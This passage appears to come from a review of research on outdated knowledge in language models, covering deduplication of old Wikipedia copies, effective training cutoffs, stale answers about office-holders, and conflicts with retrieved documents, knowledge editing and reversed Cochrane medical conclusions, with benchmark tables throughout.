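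Combining snapshots can make this worse. RedPajama uses one snapshot from each year from 2019 to 2023 and removes duplicates only within a snapshot. Suppose another site copied a Wikipedia article in early 2019 and never updated the copy. If the crawler visits both sites every year, the training set will contain five identical copies of the 2019 text from the other site and five different versions from Wikipedia, only one of them current. A sentence that Wikipedia's editors changed in 2022 could then appear eight times in its old form and twice in its new form. If the model's probabilities followed these shares, it would favour the old wording by 4 to 1.

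Developers try to remove such copies through deduplication, which *FineWeb2* (2025) defines as removing highly similar documents from a training set. The usual method, MinHash, groups documents that share many short sequences of words and keeps one document from each group. Exact copies are easy to catch this way if the program compares all the documents with each other, but near copies are harder. A common measure of similarity, the Jaccard index, divides the number of sequences that two documents share by the number that occur in either. Suppose two versions of a long article differ only in their footnote numbers, with one changed number every 30 words, and the program compares sequences of five words. Each changed number affects five sequences, so for every 25 sequences the versions share, each has five that the other lacks. Their similarity is 25/35, or 0.71. A program that treats documents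 as duplicates only if their similarity is above 0.8 would keep both.

Cheng and colleagues found two copies of the Wikipedia article on the Qing dynasty in RefinedWeb that differed only in their reference numbers. C4 contained two versions of the article on Natalie Portman that differed only in line breaks. RedPajama's developers had removed duplicate paragraphs from its crawl data, but some exact copies remained, including ten of the same text about Adam Sandler.

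Old copies of Wikipedia articles remain in training data partly because developers often compare documents only within one source or one snapshot. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) notes that deduplicating each source separately can't remove the overlap between sources, such as a Wikipedia dump and crawled copies of the same articles. Comparing all the documents takes more computing power and may not improve the model's general performance. The developers of FineWeb, a large web dataset, removed near copies within each snapshot and then tried keeping only one document per web address across all snapshots, which removed 71.5% of the remaining tokens. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), neither this nor several similar methods produced better models, so the developers left the copies in. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that a MinHash check across its whole finished dataset would have removed 85%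 of the documents. These decisions were based on general quality, and a model can do well on general tests even when most of the encyclopedia text in its training data is years old.

More thorough deduplication doesn't necessarily make a model's knowledge newer. Pythia exists in two versions, one trained on the ordinary Pile and one on a deduplicated Pile. Deduplication removed the deliberate repetition of the March 2020 Wikipedia dump. The deduplicated model no longer had a sharp minimum at March 2020, and its effective cutoff moved earlier. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to older Wikipedia text in the Pile's web pages, which the repeated dump had previously outweighed. This comparison is the closest their study comes to a controlled experiment, although deduplication also changed the rest of the Pile. It suggests that accidental copies of old text make a model's knowledge older and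 that deliberately repeating newer text can counteract this.

It also matters which copy the deduplication program keeps. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, chose not to remove duplicates across months because doing so could delete an updated page that differed from the old one in only a few key facts, and leave the outdated version in the data. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the most recently crawled document in each group of near copies. This works well for successive versions of one page, but if the crawler visited an outdated copy on another site after it visited Wikipedia, the program would keep the outdated copy. After deduplication, *FineWeb2* repeats some documents according to how many copies they originally had, which improved performance but could also make a widely copied old article common in the data again.

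### Newer models

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) applied the perplexity method to two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI and three models from Meta's Llama 3 series. All five were newer models with training data up to December 2023.

| Model | Month of lowest perplexity | Gap to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | September 2018 | 63 months |
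| OLMo 2 1B | October 2018 | 62 months |
| Llama 3.1 8B | May 2019 | 55 months |
| Llama 3.2 3B | May 2019 | 55 months |
| Llama 3.2 1B | November 2020 | 37 months |

The problem therefore persisted in models released in late 2024, and it was worse for OLMo 2 than for the first OLMo, which matched Wikipedia from early 2020. At least eight months of each gap come from the method, because the collection of Wikipedia versions ends in April 2023 and the minimum cannot fall later, but the rest of each gap is too large to explain this way. Finding out whether old copies are again the cause would require counting the Wikipedia versions in the newer training sets, as was done for RedPajama.

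Across 13 models, including eight with values taken from the earlier study, the average gap was 2.71 years. Van Adrichem and colleagues treat the gap as an error because they wanted to estimate when the training data ended. Their own estimate from verb tenses was off by only about ten months. Cheng and colleagues, however, set out to find this gap, which can occur when a model trained on text from 2023, for example, still best predicts Wikipedia as it was in 2018. The average is probably slightly too small because it uses March 2020 for three deduplicated Pythia models, although the earlier study found an older date for deduplicated Pythia.

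*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models' answers instead of their perplexity, so it could also include models whose probabilities are not public. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. The researchers checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713, roughly seven a week, whose answers would have been hard to predict. The same language model graded the tested models' answers from 0 to 2, and a statistical method called changepoint detection located the dates at which the average score shifted abruptly.

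Many models' scores dropped at two dates. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model with a reported cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Its refusal rate rose across the same periods, from 29% to 47% to 95%. Some of the first drop may therefore reflect caution, because a model can refuse to answer questions about events it learned about.

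| Model | Reported cutoff | First drop | Second drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 | December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023 | May 2024 |
| Command A | July 2024 | February 2023 | April 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | February 2023 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | February 2023 | September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | none |

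Eleven models from nine developers have their first drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the partial cutoffs correspond to phases of training, for example a main phase with text up to early 2023 followed by a smaller update. That could be true of individual models, but nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase within the same week. The web has also had less time to write about recent events, but if that were the reason, the drop would come later in models with later cutoffs. A shared cause is more likely. The questions may become harder at that point, or the developers may all have used a source that covers later events less well. Until someone distinguishes between these possibilities, the last drop is a better guide than the first to where a model's knowledge ends.

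Reported cutoffs can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may have information about events up to a few months after its stated cutoff.

News questions and Wikipedia versions can give very different dates for the same model. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B matches Wikipedia as of May 2019, but the instruction-tuned version's score on news questions did not fall until March 2023. These results are compatible because a news event from 2022 adds something to the training text without replacing anything, so the model can learn it from fairly few pages. A revised Wikipedia sentence, however, competes with every surviving copy of the sentence it replaced. A model that knows about recent events may therefore still hold outdated facts.

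### From an old page to an old answer

A low perplexity on an old page doesn't mean the model will assert the page's outdated facts, because most of the 512 tokens in each sample have nothing to do with any fact that changed. Suppose two versions of an article differ in a single token, the surname of a football club's manager, and the model gives the old name ten times the probability of the new one. The new version's perplexity is then only about 0.45% higher (a factor of 10^(1/512)). An effect that small is hard to detect in a single article, and Cheng and colleagues' curves became less consistent when they averaged over only 50 articles.

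The effect of rewording can easily be larger. Suppose the model gives the new manager's name ten times the probability of the old one's, but editors also reworded a few sentences, and 13 tokens of the old wording are each 20% more probable than their replacements. Since 1.2 to the power 13 is 10.7, the old version has the lower perplexity overall, even though the model gets the manager right. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by calculating perplexity only on proper nouns, separately for the parts of Wikipedia that changed and the parts that did not.

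Even that measure gives the model a page to continue. The opening of a 2019 article contains wording and facts from 2019, which make other facts from that year more probable. A user who asks a short question supplies none of this context. Cheng and colleagues also didn't collect answers from the models, so their results don't show whether a model would keep giving any outdated fact when resampled, asked in different words, or challenged.

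Other experiments do connect old text with old answers. For *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected about 20,000 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 has a cutoff of September 2022, but it scored best when they graded it against the answers that were correct in 2019. Cheng and colleagues had found that the same model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was also much earlier than its reported one.

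Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 on questions paired with their 2022 answers. On questions from other Wikipedia pages, its score against 2022 answers rose by up to 62%, even though the prompts didn't mention a date. The fine-tuning hadn't supplied those answers, so the model must have learned many of them in pre-training and ranked them below older ones. Similarly, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) found in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* that adding a date to questions about offices that had changed hands often brought out a newer name that the model had ranked second. In such cases, the old copies had led the model to favor the outdated answer even though it had learned the new one.

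Van Adrichem and colleagues tested OLMo 2, the model with the oldest effective cutoff in their table, more directly. They asked for the most recent instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the Summer Olympics, with three wordings for each. The base models gave the answer that was current in 2023 for only 4% of the prompts and a real but older answer for 81%, as one would expect from training on a large stock of old text. But the older answers came from many different years and did not cluster around 2018, so the effective cutoff is an average over thousands of pages rather than the date at which the model's knowledge stopped. The balance of old and new copies may be quite different for any single fact.

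## Former office-holders named as current ones

Wikidata, a free database run alongside Wikipedia, records who has held many posts and when each term began and ended. Researchers can use these dates to tell whether a person named by a model left the post before or after the model's training cutoff. For *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) used these records to write 3,511 questions on 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. Each question asks about one year between 2010 and 2026. They left out years in which a post changed hands, so every question has one right answer. They tested six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

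### Five categories of answer

Elbadry and colleagues call a fact "drifted" if the office-holder at the model's cutoff differs from the office-holder in April 2026, the date of their copy of Wikidata. They sort answers by whether the fact has drifted and which person the model named. The examples in the table come from Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has a cutoff of September 2022.

| Category | Has the fact drifted? | Question | Model's answer | Right answer | When the named holder left |
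|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Governor of the Bank of England, 2014 | Carney | Carney | – |
| Anachronism | No | Owner of Dynabook, 2020 | Toshiba | Sharp | Before the cutoff |
| Stale recall | Yes | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026 | Tuchel | Luis Enrique | Before the cutoff |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024 | Wolf | Shapiro | After the cutoff |
| Confabulation | Yes | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026 | Bilić | Jelavić | No recorded term |

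The cutoff fully explains only the Pennsylvania answer. Tom Wolf was still governor in September 2022, and Josh Shapiro had not yet won the election, so Wolf was the best answer the training text supported. In the Dynabook case, the right answer was available, because Sharp had taken control of Toshiba's laptop business in 2018.

The Paris Saint-Germain answer was already out of date at Llama 2's cutoff. Thomas Tuchel left the club in December 2020, and both Mauricio Pochettino and Christophe Galtier coached it before the cutoff. The model could not have learned the right answer, Luis Enrique, because he took over in 2023, but it could have learned a more recent one than Tuchel. Galtier had been in the job for only two months at the cutoff, but Pochettino had held it for a year and a half.

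Any answer about a drifted fact that matches no recorded holder counts as confabulation, but the model may not have invented all of these answers. Some may name real holders who are missing from Wikidata. Slaven Bilić once coached Lokomotiv Moscow, so Llama 2 may have confused two clubs with similar names.

### How often each category occurred

The table gives the number of answers in each category. It includes two groups that Elbadry and colleagues did not analyse separately.

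| Model | Stable-correct | Anachronism | Stale recall | Obsolete-current | Confabulation | Other wrong answers, fact not drifted | Other or excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 279 | 130 | 190 | 165 | 864 | 1,611 | 272 |
| Mistral 7B | 422 | 279 | 58 | 46 | 395 | 1,927 | 384 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 538 | 335 | 76 | 81 | 332 | 2,059 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 261 | 252 | 18 | 19 | 226 | 2,682 | 53 |
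| Gemma 2 9B | 763 | 545 | 71 | 56 | 135 | 1,907 | 34 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 352 | 362 | 41 | 29 | 187 | 2,287 | 253 |

The training cutoff explains fewer than half of the outdated answers on drifted facts, which are facts that changed after the cutoff. The six models together named the person who held the office at the cutoff 396 times and someone who had left before it 454 times. The models could have learned about those earlier departures, which account for 53% of the outdated answers. Training data with more old pages than newer ones, such as old Wikipedia copies in web crawls, would produce this pattern, but Elbadry and colleagues did not count pages.

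The 1,903 anachronisms also concern changes before the cutoff, but not all of them are stale answers. The category also includes answers that give a later office-holder, such as the holder from 2016 when the question is about 2012.

Confabulations were more common than outdated answers. On drifted facts, 2,139 answers matched no holder and 850 named a former one. The two numbers were close only for Gemma 2 9B, the largest model, at 135 and 127. A model has to know something about a post to give an outdated answer, so outdated answers may well make up a larger share of the errors of better-informed models, but six models are too few to establish that. Fine-tuning also matters. When van Adrichem and colleagues asked fine-tuned models for the latest holders of 18 titles, the models declined to answer 54% of the prompts and named someone who had never held the title on only 5%.

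### A probe for facts that have changed

Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe for each model to predict whether a fact had drifted. The probe multiplies each activation at the first token of the model's answer by a learned weight and adds up the results, with a high total indicating drift. They trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest, keeping all questions about one fact in the same set so that the probe could not memorise the label.

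The probe can partly rely on the year in the question, because most of the questions labelled as drifted were about years after the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues therefore retrained and retested the probe on later years only, and the AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.93, from between 0.94 and 0.98 with all years included. The year may still help the probe, since more posts have changed hands by 2026 than by 2023. But removing the temporal wording from a set of test prompts lowered the average AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.88.

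They also tried eleven detectors designed to find wrong, uncertain or inconsistent answers. The detectors' average AUROC for drift was between 0.49 and 0.56, close to guessing. Much of this failure comes from the task, because the models also got most of the undrifted facts wrong. Across all years, Llama 2 answered 279 undrifted questions correctly and 1,741 incorrectly. A detector that flagged exactly the wrong answers would flag nearly all the drifted questions, but also 86% of the undrifted ones. Its AUROC for drift would be about (1 + 1 − 0.86)/2, or 0.57, if the test questions had the same mix.

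Uncertainty is a poor guide to stale answers. When Elbadry and colleagues flagged answers above the 80th percentile of uncertainty, they missed 55% of the stale recalls. In 31% of stale recalls, the model was more certain than in its median correct answer. The researchers also state that stale recalls stay the same across samples, which would make them self-consistent errors, but they give no figures.

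The probe's weights define a direction in activation space. Elbadry and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between this direction and those of probes for correctness and uncertainty. The cosine is 1 or −1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The absolute cosines were at most 0.09, with a median of 0.025, so the directions were almost perpendicular. That alone is weak evidence that the drift signal is separate, since almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even the correctness and uncertainty probes had cosines of at most 0.15 with each other, although their scores were correlated.

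A better test is to remove the other two directions from the activations and retrain the drift probe. This changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.002, and removing ten correctness directions one after another changed it by at most 0.006. The drift signal is therefore largely independent of what a simple probe can learn about correctness or uncertainty.

A second probe distinguished stale recalls from confabulations with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about whether a wrong answer was once right. The probe may instead be detecting how much the training data said about the post. Paris Saint-Germain is much more famous than NK Lokomotiva, and a model is more likely to make up a name for a club that rarely appeared in its training data. The lowest score, for Qwen2.5, is imprecise because that model produced only 18 stale recalls.

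### Knowledge of a change or a forecast of one

A model's activations cannot record that an answer has gone out of date if the change happened after the training text ended. At most, they can contain a forecast that the post has probably changed hands by the year in the question. The simplest such forecast would depend only on how often the post has changed hands before.

Elbadry and colleagues tested such a forecast without using the models at all. If a post changed hands ρ times a year on average before the cutoff, the estimated probability of a change within t years after it is

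1 − exp(−ρt).

A football club that replaced its coach five times in ten years has a ρ of 0.5, which gives a 63% chance of a new coach within two years. For a governor's office that changes hands every eight years, the chance is 22%. On the 92% of questions that concern posts with at least one earlier change, this formula had an AUROC of 0.71 and the probe had 0.91. On the remaining 8%, the formula gives every post a score of zero, so its AUROC is 0.5, while the probe's was 0.78.

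The probe therefore detects more than the number of past changes. The rest of what it detects could still be forecasting, because text from before the cutoff contains other clues to a coming change, such as how long someone has been in office or when the next election is due. Pennsylvania's governors can serve only two terms in a row, and Wolf's second term was due to end in January 2023. A model trained on text up to September 2022 could have predicted that he would be out of office by 2024 without knowing who would replace him.

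Other evidence fits the forecasting explanation. Elbadry and colleagues counted how often the holders of each post appear near a date or a word such as "former" in Dolma, a public training set. None of the six models was trained on exactly this text, but it gives a rough idea of their training data. The probe's AUROC was 0.95 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.78 for the quarter with the fewest. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) had also found that probes could tell changeable kinds of fact, such as an athlete's team, from permanent ones. On kinds of fact the probes had not been trained on, they were correct about 74% to 89% of the time.

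The best argument that the signal is specific to each model comes from comparing models with different cutoffs. Elbadry and colleagues chose facts that changed between the two cutoffs and gave both models the same prompts. The model with the earlier cutoff received the higher drift score on 97.5% to 99.8% of the questions, so the score can't depend only on the wording of the question. But a forecast based on how often office-holders change would also give that model the higher score, because more time has passed since its cutoff and a larger t in the formula above always gives a higher probability. Some comparisons used up to 985 questions, more than a fifth of the full set, so unless Elbadry and colleagues cross-validated the scores, the probes had trained on some of these facts.

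There is also little evidence that the models use this signal when they answer. When Elbadry and colleagues removed a different direction, which separates stale recalls from correct answers, none of Llama 2's 300 test answers changed. In three other models, fewer than 10% changed. They don't report running this test on the drift probe's own direction. The evidence so far supports only the conclusion that a probe can predict well from activations whether a fact has changed, using more than how often the post changes hands.

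A forecast is still useful for deciding which answers to check. In a simulation, Elbadry and colleagues looked up 20% of each model's answers, starting with those most likely to be out of date. Ranking the answers by the drift probe found 63% of the stale facts. The turnover formula found 49%, uncertainty about the first token found 45%, and checking at random would find 20%. Among posts with no earlier recorded change, the probe found 48% and first-token uncertainty 44%, so most of the probe's advantage over uncertainty comes from posts with a history of changes. The formula needs a dated list of past holders, and anyone who keeps such a list up to date could look up the current holder. The probe needs access to the model's activations, which companies with closed models do not usually provide.

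### A newer document in the prompt

Researchers have tried to correct outdated answers by changing the year a model treats as current, but the usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents for text related to the question and adds it to the prompt. This works only if the model answers from that text rather than from what it learned in training. Two studies from 2024 came to opposite conclusions about whether it is harder to get models to do this for facts that change over time.

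*DYNAMICQA* paired each of about 5,000 questions about static or changeable facts with two versions of a Wikipedia passage, one with the original answer and one with a similar name in its place. To measure how much the passage changed the model's answers, the study sampled ten answers without the passage and ten with it, grouped each set by meaning, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups' probability distributions. For distributions p and q, this is Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when they are identical and increases as they differ more. The "coherent persuasion score" is the average divergence over all pairs of groups.

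The study also counted how often three models with about 7 billion parameters switched to the answer in the passage. They did so in 61% to 78% of trials for static facts but only 45% to 61% for changeable ones. If changeable facts really are harder to correct, retrieval is less effective for the facts users most need it to update.

Fierro and colleagues first selected facts that each model had memorised. They then gave the model a prompt of the form "Imagine that" followed by an altered fact, and asked it to complete a sentence about the same subject. They counted an update as accepted only if the model's answer exactly matched the new one. Four of the six models accepted updates to changeable facts more often than updates to permanent ones. The fine-tuned version of Llama 2, for example, accepted 53% of updates to changeable facts and 40% of updates to permanent facts that have only one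 correct answer.

Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, repeated both studies and confirmed each main result on its own data. They then applied each study's measure to the other's data. Changeable facts in *MuLan* were again easier to update in all three models when measured by the persuasion score. Changeable facts in *DYNAMICQA* were harder to update in three of four models, and about equally hard in the fourth, when measured by the success rate. The two studies therefore disagree mostly because they used different facts, and much less because they used different measures.

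The *DYNAMICQA* set is the less convincing of the two. That study treated a fact as changeable if editors had changed its Wikidata entry more than once, but an edit can correct a mistake or replace a name with a synonym. Dey and colleagues found that 1,369 of the 2,495 supposedly changeable facts had an edit count of only two. The set also includes questions whose answers do not change, such as who directed a film. *MuLan* instead classified whole kinds of fact, such as a person's employer, by whether they can change.

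That does not prove *MuLan* right. When Dey and colleagues ran its test on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, changeable facts were clearly easier to update only in the 4-billion-parameter model. In the 1-billion and 12-billion models, the success rates for changeable facts and for permanent facts with a single answer differed by less than one percentage point. Dey and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether documents reliably correct outdated knowledge.

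Neither test closely resembles the case of a former office-holder. Fierro and colleagues used made-up replacements instead of real successors, and a model told to "imagine" something may accept it without giving up the old answer. On the *DYNAMICQA* questions, the models were right only 12% to 23% of the time without a passage, so many of the answers they switched from were probably guesses. A better test would use offices for which the model reliably names a former holder, then show it a real document about the successor.

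### An older document in the prompt

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied the opposite problem in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, in which an outdated document replaces a model's correct memory. They collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision, which had told judges to defer to government agencies on unclear laws. A legal summary written in 2023 would still present the old rule as current.

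Ahmed and colleagues isolated the effect of an outdated document by counting only questions that the model answered correctly without it. In one experiment with about 50 questions per model, adding the document turned right answers into wrong ones 37% of the time for Qwen2.5 7B and 30% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. The rates rose to 75% and 66% when the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their internal knowledge. The lower rates are the better measure of the problem, since a model that follows an outdated document when told to is doing what the user asked.

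Outdated documents can also mislead stronger models. Without a document, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered at least 92% of the questions it was given, but an outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

Models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. This is encouraging, but if the trials used only questions that the models could already answer correctly, they didn't test whether a document can override an outdated memorized answer.

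Models often abandon a correct answer after reading an outdated document, so a model that abandons an outdated answer after reading a newer document did not necessarily hold that answer weakly.

Dates alone do little to solve the problem. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals of advice and gave four models the same old document twice, changing only the supposed date of the question. The document was still valid on the first date but not on the second, yet the models' answers changed little. If the prompt stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The smaller models improved less.

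The large models could therefore apply a stated expiry date but seldom worked one out from the dates they had. Few documents state when they will stop being valid, because their writers usually do not know. Search software can help by ranking newer documents higher. This reduced the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the documents' dates were accurate, but it could favour the outdated document when the dates were wrong.

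### Training the new fact into the model

A developer can also change the model's parameters so that it gives the new answer without a document. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) found in *In Praise of Stubbornness* that this can damage unrelated knowledge. They first trained OpenAI's GPT-2 small on 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 new facts unrelated to those. The new facts either contradicted nothing the model had learned or contradicted other facts it had recently learned.

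The model still got about 93% of the original facts right after ordinary fine-tuning on facts that contradicted nothing, but only 18% after fine-tuning on contradictory ones. Clemente and colleagues also tried changing only the 8,000 neurons (individual units of the network) most involved in learning the new facts, and they tested ROME and MEMIT, two methods that calculate an edit to selected parameters. The table shows the results for 10 and 1,000 contradictory facts.

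| Method | Original facts kept, 10 updates | New facts learned, 10 updates | Original facts kept, 1,000 updates | New facts learned, 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11% | 100% | 18% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning of 8,000 relevant neurons | 60% | 99% | 20% | almost 100% |
| ROME | 89% | 24% | 15% | 16% |
| MEMIT | 96% | 0% | 61% | 20% |

No method both preserved the original facts and taught the model the new ones. ROME and MEMIT did little damage with ten updates, but they mostly failed to make the changes. MEMIT's developers designed it for thousands of edits at once, so unsuitable settings may explain its complete failure on ten.

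Contradiction may not be the only cause of the damage. Ordinary fine-tuning took about twice as many passes over the data to learn contradictory facts as compatible ones, and longer training can itself erase older knowledge. However, contradictory facts also did more harm under LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, when both groups were trained with the same settings. Clemente and colleagues tested compatible facts only in sets of 1,000, so the experiments with ten facts have no such comparison. It is therefore unclear how much of the damage in those experiments came from contradiction rather than from training intensively on a few sentences.

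The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, but all three models are small and old by current standards. Each fact was a single sentence, and the model had learned the original 2,000 during brief fine-tuning, which may have left them more fragile than facts repeated throughout pre-training.

Clemente and colleagues suggest adding the new fact with its context rather than overwriting the old one. For example, a sentence saying that Shapiro succeeded Wolf in January 2023 does not contradict earlier text that calls Wolf the governor. The researchers did not test whether training on dated sentences like this would avoid the damage.

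## Medical advice that later reviews reversed

Unlike an outdated claim about who is governor, a medical conclusion that later research overturns may never have been true, since new trials don't change whether a treatment works. It is still true that a particular review reached that conclusion in a particular year. A language model can therefore hold the old conclusion with its date ("a 2014 review concluded that this treatment works") or without it ("this treatment works"), and only the undated version leads to outdated advice.

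### Conclusions that changed

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested models on questions drawn from Cochrane reviews. Cochrane is an international organisation whose reviewers collect the trials on a medical question, judge their quality and combine their results. They update many reviews as new trials appear.

Vladika and colleagues downloaded the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turned each review's objectives into a question and its conclusion into one of three answers: supported, refuted or not enough information. The resulting 16,501 questions make up a dataset called MedRevQA. Most reviews had only one version, but 4,379 formed 1,535 groups of successive versions. The answer changed in 512 of these groups, which make up a second dataset, MedChangeQA. Two annotators, one of them a physician,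 checked and corrected the answers in MedChangeQA.

Of the 512 changed answers, 115 (22%) were complete reversals between supported and refuted. The other 397 moved into or out of "not enough information." The old answers were 152 supported, 123 refuted and 237 not enough information, and the new ones were 221, 131 and 160. Because every answer changed, no question was in "not enough information" both times, so the 237 questions that left that category and the 160 that entered it add up to 397.

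### Probiotics for premature babies

One question is whether probiotics reduce the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a disease in which bowel tissue dies, in very premature or very small babies. *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about probiotics as preventive interventions?* summarises the older evidence, which came from 24 trials. Severe cases were 57% less common among babies given probiotics, and deaths from any cause were 35% less common. The 2014 review concluded that the evidence strongly supported a change in practice, so the old answer is "supported".

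The 2023 version concluded that there was "not enough information". It rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and called for more large trials.

Mistral 24B, an open model released in January 2025, answered "supported" and cited a Cochrane review from 2014. It had evidently learned the date of the old conclusion but still used that conclusion to answer a question about current research.

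This error is milder than naming a former governor, because the newer review lowered confidence in probiotics without concluding that they don't work. GPT-4o mini's instructions were not to choose "not enough information" merely because a conclusion was uncertain, so a careful reader could defend Mistral's answer.

Some wrong answers don't match the older review either. Reviews in 2006 and 2019 examined whether people with sickle cell disease should routinely take drugs to prevent malaria where it is common. The verdict was "not enough information" in 2006 and "supported" in 2019. Llama 3.3 answered "refuted". Vladika and colleagues describe this answer as outdated, but it matches neither verdict.

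### Scores against the old and new answers

Eight models each answered every question once, at temperature 0. The prompts referred to current knowledge or research but gave no date. Vladika and colleagues then graded the answers to the 512 questions twice, first against the old conclusions and then against the new ones. A higher score against the old conclusions would suggest that a model's knowledge was out of date.

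The score is macro-averaged F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. For a label such as "supported", F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's uses of the label that were correct, and recall R is the share of the questions with that label that the model identified. The last two rows of the table show scores for hypothetical models that give the same answer to every question.

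| Model | F1, old answers | F1, new answers | Difference | Answers matching the old conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | −3.0 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | −0.2 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | +7.4 | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | −4.8 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | −1.7 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | +3.9 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | −2.8 | 37.3% |
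| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | −1.0 | 37.1% |
| Always "supported" | 15.3 | 20.1 | +4.8 | 29.7% |
| Always "not enough information" | 21.1 | 15.9 | −5.2 | 46.3% |

Vladika and colleagues' conclusion that all eight models consistently rely on outdated knowledge is stronger than the scores support. The models matched the old conclusion between 32% and 41% of the time, while random guessing among three labels would match it a third of the time. Two models also scored higher against the new answers than against the old ones.

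The differences between the two gradings are also hard to interpret. "Not enough information" was much more common among the old answers, so a model that tends to choose it will look out of date and one that tends to choose "supported" will look up to date, even if neither knows any medicine. The two imaginary models in the table show differences of −5.2 and +4.8 points for this reason alone, and seven of the eight real models fall between them. The exception is Llama 3.3, whose score suggests newer knowledge. Vladika and colleagues don't report how often each model chose each label, which would help to separate a preference for certain labels from medical knowledge.

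The results by year are more convincing. On the full set of 16,501 questions, five models scored lower on average for every year after 2016 than for any year before. Training cutoffs can't explain a decline that starts so early. But most of these reviews never had a second version, so the decline shows that the models learned less about recent reviews, not that they learned an older, contrary conclusion.

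### Old reviews in the training text

Vladika and colleagues looked for a cause in Dolma, OLMo 2's training set, where the name of Cochrane's journal appears 144,493 times. They searched for the title of each review and found that older titles generally appeared more often, presumably because other writers had had more time to cite them. Old Wikipedia copies build up in a similar way, which gives models an early effective cutoff.

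The counts don't show that old conclusions outnumber new ones on the same question, because successive versions of a Cochrane review often share a title, and a page that cites a review may not repeat its conclusion. OLMo 2 is the only one of the eight models whose training text was available to search, and it did better on the new answers than on the old.

The models' explanations give some direct evidence of old sources, since many of the reviews the models cited were about ten years old. The word "Cochrane" appeared in 783 of Mistral's 16,501 answers and in more than 2,000 answers from each of the two models with extra training on biomedical papers, but in only two of GPT-4o's.

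Adding the abstract of the first PubMed search result to the prompt raised the score against the new answers by 3 to 16 points for all five models tested this way, but the best score was still only 42.2. The first result might have been an older version of the review or a different study.

### What a guideline said in a given year

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, asked models what specific guidelines recommended in specific years. Their test, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions, each about a recommendation that changed between two versions of a guideline from the same organisation. The researchers used language models to link the versions, find and check the changes, and write the questions.

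Each question offers the newer recommendation, the older one, two plausible alternatives that neither guideline recommends, and "I do not know". One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist and signs of diabetes. The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2022 guideline set the threshold for obesity at a body mass index of 25, so she is not obese under it. The 2024 guideline also uses a measure such as waist size, and she is obese according to the answer key. Guan and colleagues made the historical version of the question by changing only the year, from 2024 to 2022.

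The table shows what six of the 14 models chose when the question named the newer guideline. A few answers were invalid, so not every row adds up to 100%.

| Model | Newer recommendation | Older recommendation | Two other options together | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
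| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |
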